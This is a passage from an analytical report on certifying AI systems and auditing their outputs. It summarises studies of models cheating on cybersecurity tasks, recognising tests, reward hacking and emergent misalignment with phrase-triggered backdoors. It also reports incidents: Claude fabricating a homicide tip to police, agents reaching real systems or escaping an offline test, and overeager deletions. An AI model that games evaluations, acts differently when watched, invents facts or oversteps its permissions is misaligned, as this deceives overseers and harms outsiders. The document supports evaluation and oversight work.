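Cheating also inflates the test results that a certificate depends on. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models each attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but an audit of every run showed that they solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. A buyer who relied on the pass rate would have overestimated the models' ability by about 60%.

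The researchers then repeated the tasks with an instruction to solve them legitimately, and again with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to. Chance may explain some of those increases, because each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

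How much cheating an evaluator finds depends on how it defines cheating and how thoroughly it looks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool detected, but warns that the tool may have missed others. Human confirmation removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases, so a low rate from such a tool is weaker evidence that a model rarely cheats than a high rate is that it often does.

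An organisation testing an agent for one job faces the same difficulty. A customer service agent could score well by marking unsolved complaints as resolved, and the organisation would count these as successes unless it checked with the customers. Testing more cases would make the success rate look more precise, but it would still be too high.

### When a model recognises a test

The rule of three assumes that test cases represent the use being certified. If a model can tell a test from real work, the test cases may not represent that use, even when they have the right mix of easy and hard inputs.

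In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the discrimination scale used earlier, where guessing scores 0.5. Models and people were both better at recognising tests in which an agent used tools than chat-only tests.

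The developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* about tests of extreme situations, in which the model could attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often said that the situation looked like a test. The company expected that the model also recognised many of the tests without saying so, since they were all variants of three scenarios. It did not trust the results to represent "behavior in the real extreme situations".

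Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. But an assessor who can't rule this out should consider the worst case, in which the model never fails when it recognises a test. Let a be the share of test cases it recognises, and q its failure rate in the cases it takes for real work. The test then measures a failure rate of

(1 − a)q

If the model recognises 90% of the cases, a true failure rate of 1% will look like 0.1%. A run of n cases without a failure contains only (1 − a)n cases that count as evidence, so the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/[(1 − a)n]. For a clean test of 3,000 cases:

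| Share of test cases recognised | Cases that count | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The calculation requires a value for *a*, which can't be determined from what the model says, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

This problem is worse for general safety tests than for most tests of a single use. Anthropic had to invent its scenarios because no company has a collection of real attempts to frame someone, whereas a pharmacy can test a system on last month's prescriptions. It can also run the system on today's prescriptions without acting on the results, as researchers did with AI on live mammograms. The inputs are then the same as in real use and give the model little sign that it is being tested. An image reader that takes in one scan and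 returns one score has almost no way to distinguish a test from real use.

The advantage shrinks for agents, whose actions change what happens next. A test environment has to imitate the replies of customers and other software, and the agent may recognise the imitation. Testers also have to stage rare emergencies, so the evidence is likely to be weakest where a failure would do the most harm.

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one, which is dangerous if it treats simulated harm as harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude was told, in a partner's test setup, that it was in a simulation without internet access. The setup was misconfigured, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

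### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining a model for one job can make it behave much worse in others, so a supplier cannot assume that each use is independent. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

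A comparison group of models learned from the same insecure code, but in their examples the user had requested insecure code for a computer security class. These models did not become hostile, so the code alone did not cause the change. The change seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving the user.

Another version learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. It also gave hostile answers, even to questions unrelated to code, but almost only when the phrase was present. A test without the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong, however many cases it covered.

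The 20% applies to selected questions and a model that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, so it doesn't estimate how often commercial models behave this way. Later work has studied training closer to what might happen by accident. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used invented tasks that specified how the score would be calculated and which commands the model could use. Models that learned to cheat where it would do little harm became more willing to cheat where it would do serious harm.

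Models with similar ability to cheat can differ in how often they do so unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two open models on examples of cheating and tested them on 13 kinds of cheat that the training had not included. When the prompt asked them to look for cheats, both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

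Retesting only the jobs a supplier meant to change is therefore not enough to certify an updated model. If a pharmacy's model has been updated to write better code, the pharmacy can't assume that it still copies prescriptions as well as before. The experiments don't show that it will copy them worse, but the pharmacy has to hear about the update and retest the model on prescriptions to find out.

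### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the model whose test results the company had withheld, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a real case and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description.

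Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the false homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police among several cases in which the model took unintended actions on real websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report, Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

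Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. But the company discovered the tip in its logs only on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic in October and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

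Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip looks like a different failure, because no restriction blocked the model from completing the form, and it made up the contents.

Supporters of use-by-use certification can point out that nobody had certified anything here. The instruction "Tasks on randomly selected web pages" is too vague to define a use, and an assessor working through Khlaaf's categories would have asked early on who receives the forms. Anthropic partly agrees. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the company thinks clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but that it also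 says ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use.

That last point is the sceptics' best one. Anthropic wrote a sensible list of prohibitions, and the model took a harmful action that the list left out. An agent that files insurance claims might also make up facts to complete a form, as the model did on a police website, and its employer could certify it on thousands of complete claims without ever testing one with a required detail missing.

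Users report AI agents overstepping more often than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking, and rated about a fifth of all incidents as significant or severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks agents completed without incident, so the collection can't show how often these problems occur. But it suggests that an organisation testing only for cheating would miss most of what annoys or harms users.

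### What restrictions and live data can do

An organisation does not have to trust a model's tendencies if it can limit what the model can do. An agent that can read web pages but can't submit forms will never send the police a tip. If a refund agent can pay out at most $50 per case and handle at most 200 cases a day, it can wrongly pay out at most $10,000 a day, however it behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple guards of this kind.

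The restrictions have to be built into the software, because telling an agent what not to do reduced the problem in Dreadnode's results but did not end it. A list of prohibited actions can easily omit something, as the police tip shows. A list of permitted actions is safer because anything its writers forgot is blocked. Such a list is practical only when the job needs few kinds of action, which gives narrow uses an advantage over open-ended ones.

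Reviewers can then detect misbehaviour within those limits by auditing a random sample of finished live work, done when the agent had no reason to think it was being tested. If the agent cheats in 1% of live cases, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of cheating. If reviewers recognise only a third of the cases they see, they need a sample of about 900 for the same chance of catching one.

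Agents' logs can also help. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, concludes in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that routine monitoring could have caught every incident on its list, if someone had applied it. None of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. But evidence in logs can go unnoticed. The police tip sat in Anthropic's logs for ten weeks. When Anthropic first searched for the cybersecurity incidents, it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

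This reply works well for the refund agent. Its job needs few actions, each can do only limited harm, and a customer who isn't refunded correctly will usually complain within days. The reply works less well when the job requires a dangerous permission. The agent that deleted another team's file needed permission to delete files because its job was to free up space. Engineers could have restricted it to files that no one had opened for a month, but someone would have had to think of that rule, and the agent could still have deleted important files that no one had opened recently.

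Restrictions can also fail. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped a supposedly offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Anthropic's incidents, the agents had internet access by mistake. A certificate that relies on a restriction therefore needs evidence that the restriction works, which means testing it at least as thoroughly as the model.

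Finally, live data is limited to the outcomes that reach the organisation. If an agent omits an allergy from a patient's notes, nobody may complain for years. Harm to outsiders may never appear in the data. A company that judged the form-filling agent by completed tasks would have counted the false tip as a success, and the detectives and the victim's family, who could have objected, did not know that an AI had written it.

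## What the cases share, where they differ, and when a human check can be relaxed

How people learn of an error, and how quickly, largely explains why some organisations could relax the human check and others could not. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the false police tip in its logs, whereas Lean's kernel rejects a faulty proof as soon as it checks it. The table compares the uses but leaves out the experiments on reviewers and on cheating, because their results are relevant to every use.

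| Use | How errors come to light | How soon | Cases so far | Worst error | Can limits be enforced? | How often the system changes | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A kernel checks each step | At once | Hundreds of results | Proof of the wrong statement | Yes, the statement is fixed | Often, but it doesn't matter | Moved from the proof to the statement |
| Driverless cars | Crashes | Usually the same day | 271 million miles | Death | Mostly, but cars entered a closed road | Repeatedly | Driver removed, then freeways withdrawn |
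| Mammograms | Biopsy, or a cancer that appears later | Up to two years or more | 461,818 women in PRAIM | Missed cancer | Yes, one kind of image | Three times during PRAIM | May end for clearly normal examinations |
| Prescription renewals | A doctor disagrees | At review, though harm may take months | Not published | Harmful drug continued | Yes, a fixed drug list | Whenever the company tunes it | Still full when last reported |
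| Legal research | An expert reads the sources | When someone checks, if ever | 202 questions in the main test | Court misled | No, users can ask anything | New product within about a year | Kept |
| Customer service | A customer complains | Usually days | 26 test tasks | Ticket wrongly cancelled | Yes, by capping what the agent can do | When the supplier replaces the model | Tested only |
| Hospital record audits | Experts agree on a verdict | When they grade the case | 750 test cases | Patient misses follow-up | Partly | When the supplier replaces the model | Cut to about 30% in a simulation |

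Human checks have been relaxed most in mathematics and driving, where a program or a crash reveals errors. They have been relaxed least in legal research and prescription renewals, where finding an error takes an expert's opinion. Mammograms don't fit this pattern, because missed cancers surface slowly. But radiologists in PRAIM kept reading every examination, which gave a direct count of what would be missed without them. Any organisation whose errors surface slowly can keep its reviewers in place and make the same count before it relaxes a check.

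### Conditions for relaxing a check

The comparison suggests six conditions.

1. **Errors come to light independently of the AI and its reviewers.** Proofs meet this condition, and so do crashes. Prescription renewals don't, because the main test so far is whether a doctor who sees the same information agrees.
2. **Enough cases accumulate before the system changes.** Waymo has enough for injuries but not for deaths. PRAIM had enough to estimate the share of cancers missed, though it combined several versions. The public tests of legal tools and customer service agents are far too small.
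3. **A single error can do only limited harm.** Capped refunds meet this condition, as do hospital audits that look for general patterns of care. A crash, a missed cancer or a wrong drug can kill.
4. **Software enforces the limits of the use.** Utah's drug list can work this way, and so can a fixed theorem statement. Legal research tools accept any question.
5. **The owner knows when the system changes and can retest it first.** Waymo and Vara control their own software, but a hospital that rents a general-purpose model may not. For proofs the condition doesn't matter.
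6. **People can bring the check back.** Vara's monitoring returns a site to full reading, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. Either plan works only if trained reviewers are still available.

Formal proofs either meet each of the six conditions or don't need it, although someone still has to read the statement being proved. A refund agent with capped payments could come close to meeting them all. Each of the other uses fails at least one condition, and the kind of check to keep depends on which one. If errors do little harm but the record is short, people can review outputs after they are used instead of before. If the record is long but a single error could kill someone, the organisation needs to compare the AI with what people would have done, as Waymo and the screening studies did.

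### When a check is worth its cost

Let r be the AI's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and L the loss from an error that gets through. On average, reviewing a case saves

r × c × L

A human check is worth doing when the expected saving from a review is greater than its cost. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers catch half of the errors, and each error costs $2,000. A review then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $10, so it is worth doing if it costs $5. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.2%, the saving falls to $2 and the review costs more than it saves. The review breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%.

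The catch rate matters as much as the error rate. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the $5 review costs more than it saves when reviewers catch fewer than a quarter of the errors, as they did in some of the trials with physicians. Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how many errors they catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible sign. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

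Reviewers also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this by comparing the loss without review to the cost of review plus the loss from errors that remain afterwards. In the example, if reviewers spoil one right answer in 400, the saving falls from $10 to about $5, and the check barely pays for itself. A simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows the same effect in an environmental AI system that was right 92.7% of the time without review. Sending its doubtful cases to reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised accuracy to 93.6%, but sending them to reviewers who were right 90% lowered it to 91.3%.

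The rule also works when the loss isn't money. In PRAIM, finding each cancer among the examinations that the AI had tagged normal took about 84 hours of work from each of the two readers. A screening programme has to weigh the good those hours could do elsewhere against the harm to the woman whose cancer would be missed. A company that counts only its own losses, and not the harm to others, will stop checking too early.

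If all cases look alike, the rule leads to reviewing either everything or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers would follow this pattern. In the instructions, checking a whole brief took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 10 hours, so full checking saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewers almost always checked everything or nothing, and they switched between the two near the break-even rate. But the experimenters had told them the error rate. An organisation has to measure it, and if it stops all review, it no longer collects the evidence it used to justify that decision.

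Sometimes a check weakens without anyone deciding to relax it. Reviewers with 100 hours a month can spend six minutes on each of 1,000 outputs. If the AI starts producing 2,000, either half go unreviewed or each gets three minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that in both cases reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, and the number they miss grows with the volume. If the organisation instead reviews a planned sample properly, it at least gets an error rate it can use.

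### Catastrophic errors and errors that come together

For a rare disaster, nobody has a usable figure for r. Suppose an error would cost $10 million and a system has handled 3,000 cases without one. Its true error rate could be anywhere from close to zero to one in 1,000. A review that catches half the errors could therefore be worth anywhere from almost nothing to $5,000 per case, so the organisation can't use the rule to decide whether to pay for it. An average also treats one loss that ruins a company or kills a patient as equal to many small losses with the same total. In such cases the organisation should block the error with a simple guard or keep the check.

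Averages can also mislead when errors cluster. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and makes no errors on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day a bad update makes it wrong in 20% of cases. Its average error rate is 0.2%, so by the rule a $5 review isn't worth having. Yet the 200 errors on the bad day cost $400,000, and each review that day would save $200.

Reviewing every case all year would cost $500,000 over the 100 days and save only $200,000. Reviewing ten random outputs early each day would cost $50 a day. If the reviewers recognise every error they see, this daily check has about an 89% chance of exposing the bad update that morning, while someone can still switch the system off.

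### Designing an audit

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a month and people review a random 10%. An alarm sounds if they find three or more errors in a month. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, the sample contains 0.5 errors on average, so false alarms are rare. If the rate rises to 2%, the sample contains two errors on average, and the alarm sounds in about 32% of months. The organisation would wait about three months on average for an alarm, during which the system would make about 60 errors. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors in the sample, the average wait is about a year.

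A larger sample shortens the wait. A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM, carries evidence over from one month to the next. The total starts at zero, and each month people add the errors they found and subtract an allowance, never letting the total drop below zero. The table uses an allowance of one error for a sample of 100 and three for a sample of 300.

| Outputs audited each month | Alarm sounds at | Average wait after the rate rises to 2% | Average time between false alarms |
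|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 errors in a month | 3.1 months | 6 years |
| 100 | Running total of 3 | 3.5 months | 15 years |
| 300 | 5 errors in a month | 1.4 months | 5 years |
| 300 | Running total of 3 | 1.6 months | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 11 errors in a month | 1.0 months | 6 years |

Tripling the sample cuts the wait by more than half. The running total makes the wait slightly longer but produces about a third as many false alarms.

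The number of outputs audited matters more than the percentage. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a company that releases changes to its AI product based on test scores and audits some of the releases with live experiments. A running monitor caught a simulated outbreak of reward hacking in 96% of runs, but this required auditing 40% of releases. A company that releases more changes can audit a smaller share of them.

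Targeting audits at likely errors can achieve more than enlarging the sample. Suppose a warning sign, such as low confidence or an unusual input, marks 200 of the 1,000 outputs, and these contain 80% of the errors. If people take all 100 audits from the marked outputs and set the alarm at six errors, false alarms stay about as rare as before. When the overall error rate rises to 2%, the alarm sounds in 82% of months instead of 32%. This only helps if the warning sign predicts errors, and stated confidence did not for most of the airline agents in the Princeton study. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) similarly found that prioritizing some cases greatly reduced the number of expert checks needed, but that the gain is limited when the cases are similar.

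Targeting can also hide a fault, so an organisation should keep part of its audit random. If a new kind of error appears only among the 800 unmarked outputs, an audit confined to the marked ones will miss it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, compared reviewing only the cases an AI system had flagged with reviewing a mix of flagged and ordinary cases. In the simulation, the AI could not detect some types of error at all. When it detected 60% of the rest and reviewers corrected 80% of the flagged errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors with flagged cases alone and 25 with the mix.

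Operators can use changes in the inputs to decide when to audit more. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, considers an operator who sees every input but has a limited budget for checking whether outputs were right. If the operator audits every hundredth output, a fault that begins just after an audit goes unseen for the next 99 outputs. Cao proves that every rule based only on past audit results has a delay of this kind. Starting intensive auditing when the inputs change can avoid the delay, as long as the harmful change also alters the inputs.

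But a change in the inputs doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Cao compared a model's performance on census data from California with its performance elsewhere. The inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, yet the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses the inputs only to decide when to audit, and bases alarms only on errors that people find. A harmless change can still trigger a review of nearly every output. A clinic that installs a new mammography machine, for example, might have to go back to having people read almost every mammogram for a while and find nothing wrong.

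### What a certificate should state

A certificate should contain enough detail for someone else to work out whether it still applies. The example below is for an invented pharmacy.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Use and operating domain | Copying typed prescriptions from 12 named clinics into the pharmacy's records; handwritten ones go to a pharmacist |
| Version | Exact model, prompt, settings and connected software |
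| Failure | Wrong drug, dose or patient |
| Limit and confidence | At most one failure in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | No failures in 3,000 prescriptions chosen at random |
| Remaining checks | Random audit of 300 records a month; software blocks doses above the maximum |
| Expiry | 12 months, or the next change of version |
| Triggers for full review | Three errors in one audit, any wrong dose that reaches a patient, or a new prescription form |

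The published certificates are less complete. Doctronic's agreement lists the permitted drugs and lasts 12 months, but it doesn't tie the approval to a software version or set a failure limit. The Utah Department of Commerce set pass marks for Legion Health's agreement with doctors but didn't specify a confidence level. Vara describes the signals that restore full reading but doesn't publish the values that trigger it.

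*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the failure limit and the range of inputs before anyone tests the system. It compares the failure limit to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for faster travel. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate without needing access to the model's internals, and the system passes only if the bound is within the limit. Setting the limit first stops a company from choosing one that its system has already met.

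The procedure is more useful than the statistical tool Levy and Perl propose for it. The tool starts with inputs the system already classifies correctly and measures how often small changes, such as glare on a camera, make it fail, so it leaves out every input the system gets wrong to begin with. It also needs enormous samples. Their example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion. By the inequality they use, supporting that limit with 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion images. Even a limit of one in 1,000, at 95% confidence, would take about 1.5 million images, compared with about 3,000 error-free cases under the rule of three.

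Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and present the braking system as a proof of concept. They also warn that the tool assumes scores follow a normal distribution, an assumption that often fails for language models when the input contains typing errors. For most uses, an ordinary count of errors on randomly chosen real cases would be better evidence.

A certificate may need several error limits. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that the system with the higher average score can still do worse on the item that matters most. It recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a debit recorded as a credit. Which errors are critical depends on the use. A wrong date may hardly matter in a search index but can be disastrous if it sets a filing deadline.

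Each extra limit increases the amount of evidence needed. To show with 95% confidence that ten limits of one in 1,000 all hold at once, the system needs about 5,300 error-free cases of each kind, compared with about 3,000 for a single limit.

The operating domain can be equally hard to write down. A list of permitted ranges can include combinations that nobody has tested, such as a speed and an altitude that are each normal but never occur together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* instead builds the domain from recorded situations. A new situation scores higher the closer it is to recorded ones, and any situation that scores below a threshold counts as outside the domain.

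The researchers tested this on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, deliberately leaving out one region. A simple boundary drawn around the remaining points wrongly accepted 55% of the situations from the missing region, while their method accepted 4%. But their method was too strict. At its calibrated threshold, it recognised only 59% of valid situations for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of the true domain. An operator who relied on it would hand many safe cases to people.

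The method also identifies conditions where data are plentiful, even if the system is unsafe in them. Dangerous conditions in the recordings end up inside the domain unless someone marks them as excluded. The researchers have not tested what happens when conditions change between development and use. The method requires conditions that can be expressed as numbers, so it suits aircraft better than questions typed into a legal research tool.

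It also matters who certifies the system. Vara supplies both its system and the monitoring, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed its renewals. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), firms that assess other companies' AI make up a relatively small part of Britain's AI assurance market, so a buyer who wants an independent certifier may have trouble finding one.

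### Updates and renewal

Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever a system changes materially or its operating domain changes. Deciding which changes are material is the hard part. A new prompt is material, but a new colour for the pharmacy's screen is not. A new version of a general-purpose model should always count, even if the supplier meant to improve it only at some other job. Until the new version passes, the pharmacy has to keep using the old one or go back to full review.

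Retesting can take less work than the first test if the outputs are short. The pharmacy can run both versions on the same 3,000 new prescriptions. Where they produce identical records, a pharmacist needs to grade only one of them. If the old version's records have already been graded and the new version's differ on 30 prescriptions, the pharmacist reads 30 records instead of 3,000. This wouldn't work for legal research, where two versions would rarely write the same answer.

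A certificate should expire even without an update, because the inputs and the people using the system change. The monthly audits can supply the evidence for renewal, since they would cover 3,600 of the pharmacy's records in a year. Adding the original 3,000 clean cases gives 6,600, which would still support the limit of one in 1,000 if the audits had found no more than two errors. The pharmacy can pool the results only if the version and the mix of prescriptions have stayed the same.

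The pharmacy also has to know that the version has stayed the same. Its contract should require the supplier to announce changes. The pharmacy can also run the same small set of prescriptions through the system every day and investigate if the resulting records change.
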